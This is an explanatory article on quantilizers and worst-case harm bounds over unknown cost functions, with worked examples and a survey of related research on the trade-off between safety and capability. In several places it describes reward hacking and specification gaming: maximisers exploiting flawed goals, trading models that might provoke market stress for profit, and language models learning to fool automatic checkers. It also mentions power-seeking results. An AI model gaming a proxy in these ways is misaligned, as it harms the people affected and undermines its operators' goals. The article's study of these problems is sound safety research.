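# Worst-case bounds over unknown costs and the trade-off between AI safety and capability

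## What does it mean to bound harm under every possible cost function?

A worst-case bound over unknown costs limits the expected harm an AI system does, even though nobody has specified what counts as harm. The designers choose a reference behaviour they already tolerate, usually the way people ordinarily act, and require the system's expected harm to be at most a fixed multiple of the reference's. This must hold for every possible cost function, meaning every way of assigning amounts of harm to actions. The best-known system that satisfies such a bound is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 and developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The bound also limits how well the system can do its job, and much of the later research is about how far designers can improve performance while still bounding the harm.

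### Harm that the goal leaves out

A system that pursues an objective needs a *stated goal*, a function U that gives each possible action a score. Designers rarely manage to write everything they care about into U. In the abstract that appears in MIRI's *New paper*, Taylor gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market. U counts only the money, so if two trades earn the same amount and one of them crashes the market, both get the same score. If the trade that crashes the market earns a penny more, a system that maximises U chooses it, even without malice or a bug in the code.

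Taylor's example has since become less fanciful. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) found that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use, but described their future use by firms as plausible. According to the trade publication Treasury Today, the same report warned that models might learn that market stress raises their profits, and then act to make stress more likely. That is somewhat worse than Taylor's case, because the model would cause a crash as a means to profit rather than as a side effect.

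Hard optimisation also makes small omissions matter more. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A paperclip factory is usually more valuable to its owner when it makes more paperclips, but a factory that makes an extreme number of them is probably bad for the owner. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it "optimization amplification" when strong optimisation turns small flaws in a goal into systematic exploitation.

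A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward function can fail by misjudging a single rare answer. A text generator has three possible answers to a prompt and gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because the third answer is so rare, the scores track true quality closely over the generator's ordinary output (the correlation works out at about 0.88). But a system that maximises the score always gives the third answer, which is the worst of the three.

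### A system with 1,000 actions

For example, suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions, numbered 1 to 1,000, and action number *a* is worth *a* points on the stated goal.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability. One policy takes action 1,000 with probability 1; another takes action 3 or action 700 with probability 0.5 each. The *reference distribution*, D, holds the probabilities with which a trusted source, such as a human, would take each action. Here D gives every action a probability of 0.001, so the reference averages 500.5 points. (A real reference would be much lumpier, since people do a few things often and most things never.)

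A *cost function*, c, assigns each action the harm that the stated goal leaves out. c is unknown, and the basic theory assumes only that it is never negative. Action 412 might have a cost of 0 and action 1,000 a cost of 5,000, but c includes no hidden benefits that could offset hidden harms. One way to define c is to compare each action with doing nothing, judged by everything the operators value. If the action leaves things worse, c is the size of the loss, and otherwise c is zero.

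*Expected cost* is the average of c, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. If action 1,000 has a cost of 5,000, every other action is harmless, and the reference takes action 1,000 with probability 0.001, then the reference has an expected cost of 0.001 × 5,000 = 5.

The *density ratio* of an action, π(a)/D(a), is how many times more likely the policy is to take it than the reference is. A policy that takes action 1,000 with probability 0.5 has a density ratio of 0.5/0.001 = 500 on that action. In the text-generator example, the maximiser's ratio on the misjudged answer is 1/0.02 = 50.

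For systems that act repeatedly, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the probabilities depend on the current state of the world and compare policies by their *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and treat the market as a single state. A trader who sells at the first step and then holds forever has an occupancy of 0.1 on selling and 0.9 on holding. If the reference trader sells with probability 0.02 at every step, its occupancy on selling is 0.02, so the density ratio there is 0.1/0.02 = 5. The single-choice definitions otherwise stay the same, with occupancies in place of probabilities.

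### The quantilizer

A *quantilizer* ranks actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from the kept actions in proportion to their remaining probability. An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that falls within the top q. With q = 0.01 in the running example, the system keeps actions 991 to 1,000 and takes each with probability 0.1. It averages 995.5 points, nearly twice the reference's 500.5.

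The value of q determines whether the system behaves more like an imitator or a maximiser. At q = 1, it keeps every action and imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards 0, it settles on the best action that the reference might take, which here is action 1,000. Suppose there were a 1,001st action worth a million points that no human would ever choose. An ordinary maximiser would choose it, but a quantilizer would not at any value of q, because it never samples an action with zero probability under D.

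In the text-generator example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give the misjudged answer 20% of the time and the best answer 80% of the time, for an average quality of 0.80. The unmodified generator averages about 0.74 and the maximiser 0.4. Moderately optimising a flawed score can therefore give better results than not optimising it or optimising it heavily, although this depends on the second-ranked answer being good.

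Taylor first described the quantilizer's cost bound in a forum post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* page dates to 28 September 2015. The paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, followed at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The LessWrong page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, which seems right because the definition assumes that the system can sample from D and score what it finds.

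MIRI presented quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. A well-known problem with plain satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, since the maximiser's results would certainly be good enough. Humans rarely do that, so the reference distribution gives it a low probability, and a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either. MIRI says that a quantilizer avoids such actions, which is a little stronger than the mathematics supports. The definition implies only that a rare action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. If one human action in a million is of this kind, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it as often as once in ten thousand choices.

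### The guarantee

Let k be the *harm multiplier*, the factor by which a policy's expected cost may exceed the reference's. In words, the guarantee is that whatever the hidden costs turn out to be, so long as none is negative, the policy's expected cost is at most k times the expected cost of the reference. As a formula:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ k · Σ D(a) c(a), for every c with c(a) ≥ 0.

Both sums run over all the actions. A quantilizer satisfies this with k = 1/q, and the argument takes two lines. By construction, the quantilizer takes no action with a probability above D(a)/q. Multiply both sides of that inequality by c(a), which preserves its direction because c(a) is not negative, and add up over the actions. At no point does the argument use any knowledge of c, so a system that has never heard of market crashes satisfies the bound for market crashes too. With q = 0.1 the multiplier is 10, and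 with q = 0.01 it is 100. (Taylor also proved that no policy that satisfies the bound for a given k scores higher on the stated goal than the quantilizer does.)

How close the real cost comes to the bound depends on which actions are harmful. Suppose again that action 1,000 costs 5,000 and every other action is harmless. The reference's expected cost is 5. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes action 1,000 one time in ten, so its expected cost is 500, exactly 100 times as much. If the harmful action were number 400 instead, the quantilizer would never take it, and its expected cost would be 0. If every action cost 5, both would have an expected cost of 5. The guarantee has to cover the first case because nobody knows which case is real.

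The limit is a multiple of the reference's harm, not an absolute amount, so it is useful only if the reference does little harm on average. Ryan Carey defends this assumption in *When to use quantilization* (2019), arguing that people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Without some such assumption, no strategy can guarantee good performance, because the hidden cost could be enormous for whatever the system does. The assumption can fail. MIRI noted in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

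Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the guarantee into a floor on overall performance, defined as the stated score minus the hidden cost. A quantilizer's overall performance is at least its average score minus the reference's expected cost divided by q. If the reference's hidden cost averages at most 1 point, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a floor of 995.5 − 100 = 895.5, against 499.5 for pure imitation. If that cost can average as much as 10 points, the quantilizer's floor falls to 995.5 − 1,000 = −4.5, while imitation's is still 490.5. A gentler quantilizer, with q = 0.1, averages 950.5 points and has a floor of 850.5 at the same 10-point cost. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on how harmless the reference is, which someone has to estimate from outside the theory.

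The bound penalises concentration on any one action, whether or not optimisation produced it. A maximiser that always takes action 1,000 has a density ratio of 1,000 there, so if all the harm lies on that action, its expected cost is 1,000 times the reference's. A system that always takes action 500, which is as ordinary as any action in the example, also has a density ratio of 1,000. It fails the bound just as badly, because the hidden harm might all lie on action 500.

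For the same reason, merely mixing some imitation into the goal does not help. A common method, discussed in Carey's forum post, adds a bonus for actions that are likely under the reference and maximises the sum, but the result still tends to be one fixed action. When the actions form a continuum, such as the exact size of a trade, each single action can have zero probability under the reference, so a system that settles on one of them has no finite multiplier. Liu and colleagues meet the same difficulty in a different setting. Their assumptions do not constrain the true reward where the reference never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

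People know a good deal about which actions are harmful, and few would think that consistently taking action 500 is as dangerous as single-minded maximisation. The bound doesn't use that knowledge. It requires a policy to limit harm under every cost function, including many that nobody believes in. This leaves open whether the trade-off between safety and usefulness is a fact about capable systems or a result of requiring a bound against every cost function.

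## Why does such a bound limit usefulness as well as harm?

A guarantee against every possible cost function caps how much a policy can increase the probability of any action relative to the reference. The cap applies to valuable actions as well as harmful ones, because the guarantee uses no information about which are which. Taylor's proof of the cap is short, and the limit on usefulness follows in one more line.

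### Why no action can be more than k times as likely

If a policy π satisfies the guarantee with harm multiplier k, its density ratio is at most k on every action. The guarantee covers every non-negative cost function. For any action *b*, one such function gives *b* a cost of 1/D(b) and every other action a cost of 0. Under that function, the reference's expected cost is D(b) × 1/D(b) = 1, and the policy's is π(b)/D(b), the density ratio of *b*. The guarantee limits the policy's expected cost to k times the reference's, so this ratio is at most k.

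In the running example, let k = 10 and suppose that a policy takes action 700 with probability 0.02, which is 20 times the reference's 0.001. Suppose also that action 700 has a cost of 1,000 and every other action has a cost of 0. The reference's expected cost is then 1 and the policy's is 20, so the policy exceeds the bound even though nobody has any reason to suspect action 700. Similarly, a policy has no finite multiplier if it takes an action that the reference never takes, because a cost on that action raises the policy's expected cost but not the reference's.

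The two-line argument for quantilizers proves the converse for any policy whose density ratios are all at most k. So a policy limits harm under every cost function exactly when it never makes an action more than k times as likely.

### The most useful policy under the cap

Each action can now receive at most k · D(a) of the policy's probability, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. A policy gets the highest average score by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. The actions it uses then have a total reference probability of 1/k, so this policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/k. Any other policy under the cap gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is below its maximum, and moving that probability to the higher-ranked action never lowers the average score. With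 k = 10, no action in the running example can have a probability above 0.01, so the best policy gives a probability of 0.01 to each of actions 901 to 1,000 and averages 950.5 points.

In a forum thread, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the questioner proposes discarding the most extreme actions too, or always taking the action at the 99th percentile. If nothing is known about costs, both changes weaken the worst-case bound. Dropping the top ten actions and sampling from 901 to 990 lowers the average from 950.5 points to 945.5 and raises the largest density ratio from 10 to about 11.1. Always taking action 990 raises the ratio to 1,000. According to a reply in the thread, the proposal would make sense if designers knew the distribution of the errors in the stated goal, because they could then work out the best percentile and take that action every time,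 although small mistakes about the distribution can change the answer a lot.

Carey proves a version of the optimality result for overall performance. For any policy that stays within the actions the reference might take and has a largest density ratio of 1/q, some permitted cost function brings overall performance down to the quantilizer's floor or below. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introductory post on quantilizers, concludes that designers might as well build something like a quantilizer if it's easy to specify a policy known to be safe and hard to specify anything about costs except that they are non-negative. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, and people can usually specify something more about costs.

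### The same cap applies to usefulness

MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system that is supposed to cure cancer and finds that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. If the reference distribution makes such a plan rare, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. But a real cure is rare in human behaviour too. A reply in the forum thread points out that designers who want a system to do something unlikely can't also restrict it to likely actions. If people would choose the perverse plan and the real cure equally rarely, the cap limits both equally.

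The general version is a one-step derivation. Suppose U is never negative. The guarantee covers every function that assigns each action a non-negative number, and U is a function of that kind. Put U in the place of c:

Σ π(a) U(a) ≤ k · Σ D(a) U(a).

So the policy's expected usefulness is at most k times the reference's. The bound doesn't depend on c measuring harm. If designers require a trading system to cause at most ten times the expected harm of human traders, whatever harm turns out to be, they also limit its expected gross winnings to ten times the traders'. Similarly, if c is 1 for every action that succeeds at a task and 0 for every action that fails, the guarantee limits the policy's chance of success to k times the reference's.

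*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on mixing imitation with maximisation, gives an example. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way a human does. If the AI learns to imitate how the human fills in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its reference will probably fail too, although the AI could solve the puzzle by its own method. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts, the quantilizer needs k = 500,000 for an even chance of success.

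The inequality binds when most of the value is in actions that the reference rarely takes. It doesn't restrict the policy in the running example with k = 10, because it allows an average of up to 5,005 points and no action is worth more than 1,000. But suppose that one action is worth 1,000 points, the other 999 are worth 1 point each, and the reference still takes each action with probability 0.001. The reference then averages 1.999 points. With k = 10, a policy can take the valuable action with probability at most 0.01, so its average is at most 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99 points, while a maximiser gets 1,000. The limit is the same even if the valuable action is harmless. To reach an average of 500 points, the designers would need k of about 500.

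(The direct inequality gives 19.99 here, which is looser than it needs to be. Subtracting the lowest value, 1 point, from every action before applying the guarantee, and adding it back afterwards, gives exactly 10.99. The same subtraction extends the derivation to goals with negative scores, as long as the scores have a lowest value. The multiplier then applies to the amount above that value.)

To escape the limit, designers need a cost class that leaves out both U and functions that resemble it. If the class still contains a function that lies everywhere between U and 2U, the policy's expected usefulness is at most its expected cost under that function, which is at most k times the reference's cost, which is at most 2k times the reference's usefulness. Replacing U with a scaled-down copy doesn't help either, because the guarantee for U/1,000 implies the guarantee for U. The designers have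 to know something that rules out the whole family, for instance that certain valuable actions are safe. That is a strong claim about a goal they don't fully trust, because the worry about hard optimisation was that the goal goes wrong at the highest-scoring actions.

A recent proposal for language models has the same difficulty. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines several models, assuming that a certain number of them are safe. It doesn't require information about which ones are safe or what an unsafe answer looks like. It draws a candidate answer from the models' average distribution and is more likely to accept it the more the models agree on it. With three models, of which two are assumed to be safe, the chance of acceptance is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If two models give an answer a probability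 of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.1, the algorithm accepts it about 3% of the time. If two of the models would never give the answer, the algorithm never accepts it, whether it's a recipe for a weapon or a proof that only one model can produce. After a set number of rejections, the algorithm abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which proposes a successor, objects that the frequent abstentions make the method less useful.

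### Choosing q

The proof identifies the best policy for a given k, but the designers still have to choose k. One way is to maximise the floor on overall performance, or guaranteed value. In the running example the quantilizer averages 1,000.5 − 500q points, so if the reference's hidden cost averages at most 5 points, the guaranteed value is

1,000.5 − 500q − 5/q.

| q | k | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
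|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 | 500.5 | 5 | 495.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 750.5 | 10 | 740.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 950.5 | 50 | 900.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 995.5 | 500 | 495.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |

The guaranteed value peaks at q = 0.1, where it is 900.5 points, compared with 495.5 for imitation. As q falls to 0.1, discarding low-scoring actions raises the score by more than the growing multiplier raises the possible cost. Below 0.1, the score can rise only slightly, while the possible cost keeps growing in proportion to 1/q. At q = 0.01, the guaranteed value is exactly the same as imitation's, although the system scores nearly twice as many points.

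A moderate mistake about the reference's hidden cost lowers the guaranteed value only slightly. If that cost can average 20 points instead of 5, the best choice is q = 0.2, which guarantees 800.5, but a designer who stays at q = 0.1 is still guaranteed 750.5. If it can average 100 points, q = 0.1 guarantees only −49.5, while imitation guarantees 400.5.

The peak at intermediate values of q also depends on the scores rising gradually from one action to the next. In the example with a single valuable action, the guaranteed value is 1 + (0.999 − h)/q, where h is the largest average hidden cost of the reference. If h is below 0.999, the guarantee improves as q shrinks, until the system always takes the valuable action. If h is above 0.999, imitation has the best guarantee. An intermediate q is never the unique best choice, because reducing q increases the gain from the valuable action and the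 possible harm by the same factor.

### The trade-off under other assumptions

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they sample several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N. The reward model is trained to approximate what people want, and it makes mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) develops a theory of when such selection goes too far. Its guarantees depend on coverage, which is roughly how much probability the original model gives to the answers that the selection favours.

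*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a formula for how much usefulness can be lost by controlling coverage. A parameter β sets how strongly the method keeps to its reference distribution. The formula bounds how far the method can fall short of any alternative policy. One part of the bound grows with β and with how concentrated the alternative is, while another grows as β shrinks and depends on the reward model's error. The paper's assumption about mistakes differs from Taylor's, requiring only a finite average squared error under the reference, but the result still has one loss that rises with β and one that falls, much like 500q and 5/q. The paper also notes that limiting concentration is easy in itself, since a system can avoid optimising.

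*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) describes a system that learns from recorded data how to take patients off heart-support devices. A "density budget" controls how far the learned policy may stray from situations well covered by the data. A smaller budget gives a tighter guarantee but allows less exploration, and the paper calls the corresponding term in its bound "the price of conservativeness".

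Not all of these methods provide the guarantee against every cost function. According to a comment under *Explained Simply*, language-model training commonly includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio instead of capping the largest ratio. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* notes that a policy trained with an averaged penalty may still make some actions much more likely than the reference does. That leaves more room for unusual behaviour, both valuable and harmful.

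### What changes when the costs are known

Suppose the operators learn that action 1,000 costs 5,000 points and that every other action is harmless. The system can then take action 999 every time, for 999 points and no harm. Its density ratio on that action is 1,000, far above a worst-case bound of k = 10, but the bound was needed only because nobody knew the costs. Without this knowledge, the best the designers could guarantee was 900.5 points.

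*LexiSafe* (2026) is a method for known costs. It learns from recorded data in which each step has a cost, and it prioritises keeping that cost low over earning reward. Its shortfalls in safety and performance come from estimation error, so they shrink with more data. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times the data. More samples are also needed when the recorded behaviour covers the learned policy poorly. Departing from the reference therefore requires more data rather than a loss of usefulness. A quantilizer can't use more data in this way, because data about the stated goal doesn't reveal which actions are harmful.

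Knowing the costs doesn't make every task safe, though. Suppose every action above 900 has a cost of twice its score, and the operators know it. Action 900 is then the best choice, because the harm from any higher-scoring action outweighs its score. Similarly, testing a vaccine by deliberately exposing people to a lethal virus would be dangerous even if everyone involved understood every risk. In such cases the trade-off between achieving more and causing less harm comes from the task itself, so choosing a different cost class won't remove it.

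### What a system can guarantee and what it does

The proof establishes a trade-off between usefulness and the guaranteed limit on harm. Actual harm depends on the true cost function. In the example with a single valuable action, if that action is harmless, a maximiser earns 1,000 points and causes no harm, while a system with k = 10 gives up 989.01 points for protection it didn't need. If the action is a disaster, the maximiser causes the disaster every time. The theorem doesn't show which case is more common.

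Carey's experiments show that results can differ greatly from guarantees. They compared quantilizers, imitators and reward-maximising learners in three simulated games, each with a flawed stated goal. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, the stated goal rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to travel forwards, it rewarded leaning. In Video Pinball, the stated goal was the ordinary score, and the designer was assumed to dislike a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers.

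In all three games, the maximisers did well on the stated goal and badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them on the true goal. But the theory gave no guarantee for quantilizers in Mountain Car and Hopper, because the hidden part of the reward there had no upper limit. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In Video Pinball, the one game where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey suggests this may be because a trained system only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. The Video Pinball data consisted of 380 recorded games, so the top 1% is fewer than four of them. We can't conclude much about quantilizers in general from five training runs per system, but the experiments do show that a guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for beating the alternatives.

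*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) measures the trade-off directly, as the percentage by which cost falls for each 1% of reward given up. On one simulated navigation task, its algorithm, SafeQIL, had the best ratio of the methods tested. On pessimistic estimates, giving up 1% of the reward reduced cost by 0.39%. These estimates allow for variation in the measured costs and rewards but not for every possible cost function, so the figure describes that task and is little evidence about harms that the benchmark doesn't count.

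*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that capable systems with imperfect goals actually do badly. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe, doing worse than if it had ignored the proxy, unless the designers put an astronomical number of bits into specifying the proxy. If the designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, however, then for any number of bits there is some proxy with which it does better than if it had ignored the proxy. This supports a middling amount of optimisation on the basis of actual outcomes, not just what anyone can prove in advance. But the result is a theorem about a model, and how far it applies to real systems depends on whether true goals are as hard to specify as they are in the model.

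### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with fewer bits?

Some critics argue that quantilizers are an old idea in a new form, because a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximiser that can send only about log₂(1/q) bits of output. That is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

In a long list of actions drawn at random from the reference, on average one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q. The first such action therefore tends to appear about 1/q places down the list, and naming its place takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximiser allowed to output slightly more bits than this can match a quantilizer. Conversely, if the reference picks strategies by writing random computer programs, a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer with q set to that probability will then find something at least as good as the best n-bit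 strategy. Many safety researchers consider restricting an AI's output an inadequate safeguard, so the critics conclude that quantilization is inadequate as well.

The arithmetic is right. The logarithm of the largest density ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, and a cap of k = 100 limits it to 6.6 bits. But the conclusion doesn't follow for every reference. Twenty bits can pick out one item in about a million, and the danger depends heavily on whether the items are random programs or things that a person might do. With random programs, a short description might be enough to pick out something drastic. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform reference among the decision rules to which its results about power-seeking apply, which supports the critics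 where the reference is that indiscriminate. But a human reference isn't uniform, and the guarantee is useful only with a reference that does little harm.

The equivalence is also about scores, and a limit on bits does not guarantee a bound on harm unless the system also samples fresh actions from a trusted reference. If a system draws ten fresh actions from the reference and takes the best, it can take a given action only if at least one of the ten draws produced it. The probability of that action is therefore at most ten times the reference's, and the system satisfies the guarantee with k = 10. In the running example it averages about 910 points, compared with 950.5 for the quantilizer with the same k. If the designers instead fix the list of ten actions in advance, the maximiser still sends the same few bits, but it takes the same action every time, so the density ratio is 1,000 and the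 guarantee with k = 10 fails.

The critics have a point about capability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 optimizes about as much as someone who looks through a hundred human attempts and picks a good one. That may be enough to draft a contract or plan a delivery route. But if a disease has defeated everyone who has tried to cure it, the best of a hundred ordinary attempts will most likely fail too.

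## How does the limit change with the costs the bound must cover?

The cap on density ratios follows from assuming only that costs are never negative and that the reference's average cost is small. Under different assumptions, a similar argument gives a different limit. Each class of costs has its own measure of how far a policy may move from the reference, and a policy that fails badly by one measure can pass easily by another. For example, a policy that always takes action 500, the middle-sized trade, has a density ratio of 1,000, but it is about as safe as imitation if a trade's harm depends only on its size.

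We can compare the measures using the quantilizer with q = 0.01, which samples from actions 991 to 1,000. We call this the top-ten policy.

### Assuming that extreme costs are rare

Write w(a) for the density ratio π(a)/D(a). The policy's expected cost is then the reference's average of w times c:

Σ π(a) c(a) = Σ D(a) w(a) c(a).

If the designers know only that c is non-negative and averages at most h under the reference, the worst cost function puts all the harm where the density ratio w is largest. The limit is therefore h times the largest value of w, which is 100h for the top-ten policy.

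This worst case needs an extreme cost function, which with h = 5 can put a cost of 5,000 on a single action. Designers who consider that implausible can instead limit the *root mean square* (RMS) cost, which is the square root of the average squared cost under the reference. A cost of 5 on every action and a cost of 5,000 on action 1,000 alone both average 5, but the RMS is 5 for the first and about 158 for the second.

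The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two RMS values, then gives

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (RMS cost under D).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes in a short proof that w always averages 1 under the reference, so the average of w² is 1 + χ². For the top-ten policy, w is 100 on 1% of the reference's probability and 0 on the rest, so the average of w² is 100, χ² is 99, and the multiplier is 10.

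The multiplier is ten times smaller, but it now applies to the RMS cost, which can be larger than the average cost. If action 1,000 costs 5,000 and the others are harmless, the RMS limit is about 1,581 points, which is weaker than the 500 points that follow from the average cost. If every action costs 5, the RMS limit is 50 points and the limit from the average cost is still 500. So the new assumption helps only if the designers have reason to think that no rare action is catastrophic.

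A further assumption gives the KL divergence, the policy's average of ln w. Suppose that the designers limit an *exponential moment* of the cost, which is the reference's average of e^(c/τ), where τ is a scale in points that they choose. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality says that

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ τ · [KL + ln(average of e^(c/τ) under D)].

The top-ten policy has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With τ = 10 and an exponential moment of at most 2, its expected cost is at most about 53 points. The policy that always takes action 1,000 has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a limit of 76 points, so making the largest density ratio ten times as big adds only 23 points to the limit. But assuming an exponential moment of at most 2 is a strong assumption. In this example, it rules out a cost above about 69 points on any single action, because one such cost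 would push the moment past 2.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) reason in the opposite direction, from penalties to cost classes, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They show that maximising a reward minus a divergence penalty is equivalent to playing against an imagined adversary who may alter the reward within a certain set, which depends on the penalty. The policy's expected reward after any allowed alteration is at least the value of the penalised objective. Under a KL penalty, the adversary can lower the reward of some actions only by raising the reward of others. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A developer who adds a penalty has in effect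 chosen a cost class, even if they only meant to stabilise training.

### The best policy changes too

Under a cap on the largest density ratio, the best policy is the quantilizer. Under a limit on chi-squared divergence, the best policy instead weights each action by how far its score lies above a threshold. One such policy gives action 1,000 a probability of 13/91, action 999 a probability of 12/91, and so on down to 1/91 for action 988. It averages 996 points, half a point more than the top-ten policy, and its multiplier on the RMS cost is 9.94 instead of 10. But it is worse when measured by the largest density ratio, because its ratio on action 1,000 is 143.

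Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the best policy for a whole family of measures, the Rényi divergences, which have an order α above 1. Except when the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring actions, the best density ratio is proportional to

(U(a) − t)^(1/(α−1))

for actions that score above a threshold t, and zero for the rest. The order α = 2 corresponds to chi-squared divergence and gives the straight-line weights above. As α grows without limit, the exponent shrinks to zero, every action above the threshold gets the same density ratio, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. As α falls to 1, the divergence becomes KL, and the best density ratio grows exponentially with the score. So a quantilizer is the most cautious member of the family about concentrating on the very best actions,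 and a KL-penalised policy is the least cautious.

### Costs with a ceiling

Suppose instead that every cost lies between 0 and B. The worst cost function assigns a cost of B to each action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and 0 to the others. The policy's expected cost can therefore exceed the reference's by at most B times the *total variation distance*, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.99 for the top-ten policy.

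This measure barely penalises concentration. Always taking action 1,000 has a total variation distance of 0.999, so a designer who already accepts the top-ten policy risks almost nothing more by maximising. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy moves all the probability of actions 1 to 500 onto action 1,000. It averages 875.25 points and makes action 1,000 about 501 times as likely as the reference does. The policy could also move that probability to an action the reference never takes, because no action can cost more than B.

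KL penalties are also useful when costs have a ceiling, even if the designers can't say anything about exponential moments. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models that train on rewards from an automatic checker and sometimes learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose such an answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the rate of these answers by at most 10 percentage points. That keeps them rare only if the reference model seldom produces them. At 4.6 nats, the inequality no longer limits the rate. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and the policy may get the most reward by moving towards answers that fool the checker.

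### Costs built from known features

People usually judge an action's harm by its features. For a trade, these might include its size, how much borrowed money it uses and how hard it is to reverse. Suppose that an action's cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. A policy's expected cost is then the same weighted sum of its average features. If the weight vector has a length of at most W, the policy's expected cost can exceed the reference policy's by at most W times the distance between their average feature vectors.

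In the running example, suppose the only feature is trade size, defined as the action's number divided by 1,000. The average size is 0.9955 under the top-ten policy and 0.5005 under the reference, so the distance between them is 0.495. With W = 20 points, the extra cost is at most 9.9 points. A policy that always takes action 500 is only 0.0005 from the reference, so its extra cost is at most 0.01 points.

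| What the designers assume about costs | Measure | Top-ten policy | Always action 500 | Limit on the top-ten policy's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, average at most h under the reference | Largest density ratio | 100 | 1,000 | 100h |
| RMS at most s under the reference | Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 999 | 10s |
| Average of e^(c/τ) at most M under the reference | KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 6.9 nats | τ(4.6 + ln M) |
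| Between 0 and B | Total variation distance | 0.99 | 0.999 | Reference's cost + 0.99B |
| Proportional to size, weight at most W | Distance between average features | 0.495 | 0.0005 | Reference's cost + 0.495W |

Only the last row distinguishes an ordinary action from an extreme one. The other measures depend on how probabilities change, and ignore what the actions are. (Always taking action 1,000 has the same first four values as always taking action 500.)

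A linear class can also permit actions the reference never takes. Suppose someone invents a new kind of trade of size 0.5. No human has ever made it, so its density ratio is infinite. But it shares a feature, size, with familiar trades, so under the linear assumption it costs almost exactly what the average human trade costs, and the system may make it every time. If the new trade is dangerous for a reason that isn't on the list of features, such as exploiting a bug in the exchange's software, the limit doesn't cover it. Some methods for constructing safe sets of actions depend on the same kind of list.

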